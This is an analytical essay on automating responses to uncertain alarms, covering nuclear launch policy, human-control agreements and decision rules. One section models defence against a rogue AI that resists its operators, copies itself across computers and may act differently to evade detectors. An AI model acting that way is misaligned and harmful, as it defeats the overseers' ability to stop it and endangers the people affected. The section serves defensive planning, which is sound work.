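The estimated probability of an inadvertent war has a mean of 2% a year and a median of 0.9%, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would never believe a false alarm in calm times, the mean falls to 1% and the median to 0.3%. The historical record is a weak test of these figures, because even at 2% a year there would have been a 47% chance of getting through the 37 years the model covers without such a war.

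Giving leaders more time greatly reduced the risk. The median risk fell from 0.9% to 0.3% a year if both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and to 0.5% if each country lowered its alert level half of the time.

Reducing false alarms lowered the estimated risk less than one might expect, partly because the model estimates the chance that officers will take an alarm seriously from the number of past alarms they dismissed. With fewer past alarms, there is less evidence that officers dismiss them, so the estimated risk from each alarm rises. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give more weight to the ranges and overall trends than to particular values. Some of their assumptions probably overstate the risk, while the failures they left out would add to it.

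The model leaves out the possibility that high alert deters deliberate attacks. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, say the best alert level depends on the relative probabilities of deliberate war and war caused by a false alarm. If both kinds of war are equally bad and the medians above are right, constant high alert is better than high alert half the time only if it lowers the chance of a deliberate attack by more than 0.4 percentage points a year. Barrett and colleagues avoided this question by assuming that each country could lower its alert level secretly, so its opponent would never know when to strike.

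Baum and colleagues declined to estimate either probability because that would require too much guesswork. They compiled 60 incidents that might have threatened to become nuclear wars, but experts disagree about how close they came. In one, during the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet submarine commander may have ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo before another officer refused to allow the launch, though some accounts say the submarine was never close to firing. Critics and supporters of fast launch can therefore interpret the same incidents in opposite ways. A Hudson Institute study describes their dispute as a tension between the risks of deliberate use and of accidents.

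### The case for and against automated launch

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) sets out the main arguments about giving machines a role in nuclear decisions. Supporters point out that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles leave less time to respond. They argue that an automated system could guarantee retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders, which should deter such an attack. They add that better software might make early warning more accurate and so give leaders more time to think.

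Very few scholars want a machine to make the launch decision. The Soviet Union came close to automating it with a system called Dead Hand. Once switched on, the system checked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not reach the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. Dead Hand was therefore slow by design, and it left the last step to a person.

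Opponents argue that a warning system can't learn from real nuclear attacks because there have been hardly any. People may also trust the system too much. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a warning of US missiles was false and didn't report it up the chain of command. A successor who had seen the system correctly report "no attack" for years might be less sceptical of a warning. Hackers could attack the system too, and any mistake could spread before a person noticed.

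Schwartz and Horowitz tested a less familiar argument for automation, that it makes threats more believable. In their experiments, people in Britain read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In one version, Russia threatened to use a nuclear weapon if NATO intervened with missiles or aircraft, with President Putin making the final decision. In another, a computer would launch the weapon automatically if NATO intervened that way.

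In the first experiment, with 800 members of the public, the automated threat raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points compared with the threat Putin controlled. Strong opposition to defying Russia rose from 10.9% to 20%. The wording stressed that a computer "rather than Putin" would decide. Two later experiments, one with about 1,060 members of the public and one with 117 Members of Parliament, removed this phrase. Automated threats had some advantage in all three experiments, though not consistently. People's answers about a hypothetical invasion may also differ from what a government would do in a real one.

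The automated threat is more believable because nobody can decide at the last moment not to carry it out, but this also means nobody can stop a launch after a false alarm. Automation might reduce the number of real attacks while making each false alarm far more dangerous. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that their results don't mean states should adopt such systems. The scenario also used automation to protect an invasion, a use that would make the world less safe even if the machine never failed.

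Falcone and colleagues support a different way to reduce time pressure, which they call "decide under attack". The president could order a delayed strike after a warning and cancel it if the warning proved false. The strike would still go ahead if an attack killed the president or cut communications, so leaders would have less reason to hurry.

This is a timed handover whose default action is catastrophic. An opponent could start a war by faking a convincing warning and then blocking the cancellation. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but reply that the delay gives the president time to try other means of communication. These should still work, because no real attack has destroyed them. The reply is weaker if the opponent can fake a warning on several systems, because that opponent may also be able to disrupt several means of communication.

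In November 2026 the US and Chinese governments endorsed human control in general terms. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that both agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). President Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, while President Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The talks built on a narrower principle from 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons (The News International, *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI*, 2026).

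Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the new agreement will work. "Involved" could mean that humans are in the loop or only on the loop. An officer who has two minutes to decide and no access to the raw sensor data could satisfy the rule while adding almost no information. As Bessent described it, the agreement also doesn't specify how far AI may shape the warning that a human acts on. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) therefore calls for agreements that turn the principle into operational safeguards.

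Such agreements may be easier to reach than traditional arms control. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. But Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests there may be more room for cooperation on AI in nuclear systems than on other AI or nuclear questions.

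### Defence against a rogue AI

A rogue AI pursues goals its operators did not intend and resists their attempts to stop it. The argument for machine-speed defence is that a rogue AI could copy itself to new computers before a person had read the first alert. Jarvis, Britain's security minister, made a similar argument about cyberattacks in general, and the worm simulations of 2003 support it for self-spreading software.

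The speed argument shows that delay is harmful, but not that the alarm is reliable or the response is safe. Chismon's objection that a botched defence can look much like a successful attack is stronger when the defence is to shut down a country's computers.

Shutting down computers costs about the same whether or not the alarm is real. If a response costs C and prevents a share s of the harm L, it is better than doing nothing only when the posterior q satisfies

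qsL > C

If a milder response is available, the drastic one must also prevent enough extra harm to justify its extra cost. The figures below are invented and assume that an unchecked rogue AI would do $100bn of harm.

| Response | Cost | Harm prevented | Posterior needed to beat doing nothing | Posterior needed to beat the next milder response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke one agent's passwords | $10m | 20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
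| Isolate one company's data centres | $1bn | 50% | 2% | 3.3% |
| Shut down every large data centre in the country | $30bn | 80% | 38% | 97% |
| Attack suspected machines abroad | $70bn, including the risk of war | 60% | Never better | Never better |

The national shutdown looks reasonable at a posterior of 50% if the only alternative is to do nothing. If isolating one company is also an option, the shutdown needs near certainty to be the better choice. Besides saving money, having milder measures ready therefore removes much of the case for automating the drastic ones. But if early isolation usually failed, preventing only 10% of the harm, the national shutdown would beat it at a posterior of about 41%.

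These answers depend on inputs that nobody can yet measure well. Researchers can't calculate a base rate for catastrophic attacks by rogue AIs because none are on record. They can test a detector on staged cases, but a capable system might behave differently when it is trying to avoid detection. They also can't easily test a national shutdown, which might fail to reach copies in other countries and might disable hospitals. The harm from revoking a single agent's passwords is much easier to measure, so that response is the best candidate for full automation.

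A counterattack also has to hit the right party. In September 2026, US and Chinese security experts warned that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyber operation. Each government might then have minutes to judge whether the other country had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). The experts urged both governments to prepare for such cases.

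Suppose an alarm has a 60% chance of being real, but half of real intrusions come from AI systems that no government controls. Retaliating against the other government would then be right at most 30% of the time. A model that includes only attack and false alarm leaves this out. Disconnecting the affected network is useful whoever is responsible, which is another reason to separate permission to contain an attack from permission to strike back.

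### Mistakes that many responders share

A company's estimate of expected loss can be misleading if it considers only its own shutdown. Suppose 100 companies install the same responder. One false shutdown costs $1m, but the cost per company rises when many go offline together, because their customers have nowhere else to go. If n simultaneous shutdowns cost $1m × n², a faulty update that triggers all 100 responders costs $10bn, or $100m per company. This is the same as the cost of the catastrophic false shutdown in the electricity example.

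With the original inputs, waiting would be better for the group as a whole than acting at once if about 3% of false alarms, or one every three years, were shared in this way. This assumes that the 100 analysts judge independently, so that only about ten approve the shared false alarm. If each company counts only its own $1m, it will still choose to act at once.

A defender of expected loss would say that the company erred by counting only its own losses. A regulator or insurer could apply the same formula to all 100 companies together. That answers the objection in principle, but in practice someone must be able to do the calculation and enforce the result. The companies can also reduce the shared risk by installing updates at different times or using different detectors.

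### Escalation between two automated sides

The harm from a false alarm also depends on how others respond. Schwartz and Horowitz recount how automated trading systems wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market in minutes during the "flash crash" of 2010. The market recovered, but a country may not recover from a military exchange that escalates as quickly.

Suppose two countries have automated systems that can launch cyber counterattacks. After each counterattack by one side, the other responds with probability r. A single mistake then leads on average to this many counterattacks:

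1/(1 − r)

If r is 0.5, the average is 2, and if r is 0.9, it is 10. If people on one side review each response and approve only a tenth of those the machine would have made, the average at r = 0.9 falls from 10 to about 1.2, even though the other side remains fully automatic.

One careful side can therefore prevent most of the escalation, but it alone suffers the harm of responding late to a real attack. Each country would prefer the other to be the careful one. An agreement that both will keep people involved could solve this problem if each can tell whether the other is complying. In the model, human involvement helps by lowering r. It does this even if the people are no better than the machine at recognising real attacks, as long as they are less ready to retaliate.

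### Choosing without probabilities

Under deep uncertainty, when people can't agree on the probabilities, they can use minimax regret instead of expected loss. It picks the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest, and it requires only a range of base rates, not an estimate of how likely each one is.

For the company with the $100m false shutdown, suppose the lowest plausible rate is one attack a century. The table shows each policy's largest regret for three upper limits on that rate, with the original analyst and alarm threshold.

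| Highest plausible rate | Isolate at once | Wait for the analyst | Ignore the alarm | Minimax-regret choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 attacks a year | $999m | $99m | $10m | Ignore |
| 5 attacks a year | $999m | $99m | $174m | Wait |
| 50 attacks a year | $999m | $1,118m | $3,755m | Isolate |

Minimax regret's recommendation changes whenever the upper limit does, and there is no obvious place to set that limit for a threat without precedent. The method avoids relying on a disputable probability, but it depends on a worst case that is also open to dispute. Defenders of expected loss can fairly reply that their method gives an extreme rate less weight when it seems unlikely.

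The calculation is still useful when one policy does well across every proposed range. If everyone agreed that there could be at most five attacks a year, they could rule out automatic isolation without settling the base rate.

### Losses that end the game

Averages also hide the difference between many small losses, which can be made up later, and one that a company or country can't survive. If the chance of inadvertent war were 2% a year, the chance of one within 50 years would be 64%.

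Expected loss need not be measured in money. A company can assign bankruptcy a much larger loss than its accounts would show, and a government can do the same for nuclear war. But this does little to settle a launch policy if both a deliberate attack and an accidental launch would end in nuclear war. Assigning nuclear war a larger loss raises both expected losses by the same proportion, so the choice still depends on the two probabilities, which Baum and colleagues declined to estimate.

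Another approach is to cap the probability of a catastrophic mistake and then minimise expected loss within that limit. Suppose the company allows at most one false shutdown in 1,000 years. Under the bell-curve model, its automatic responder would catch only 32% of attacks, and the cap would raise the yearly loss by $26m, from $42m to $68m. A cautious board might accept that increase, but the company would need about 3,000 years of traffic without a false alarm to confirm that the responder met the limit.
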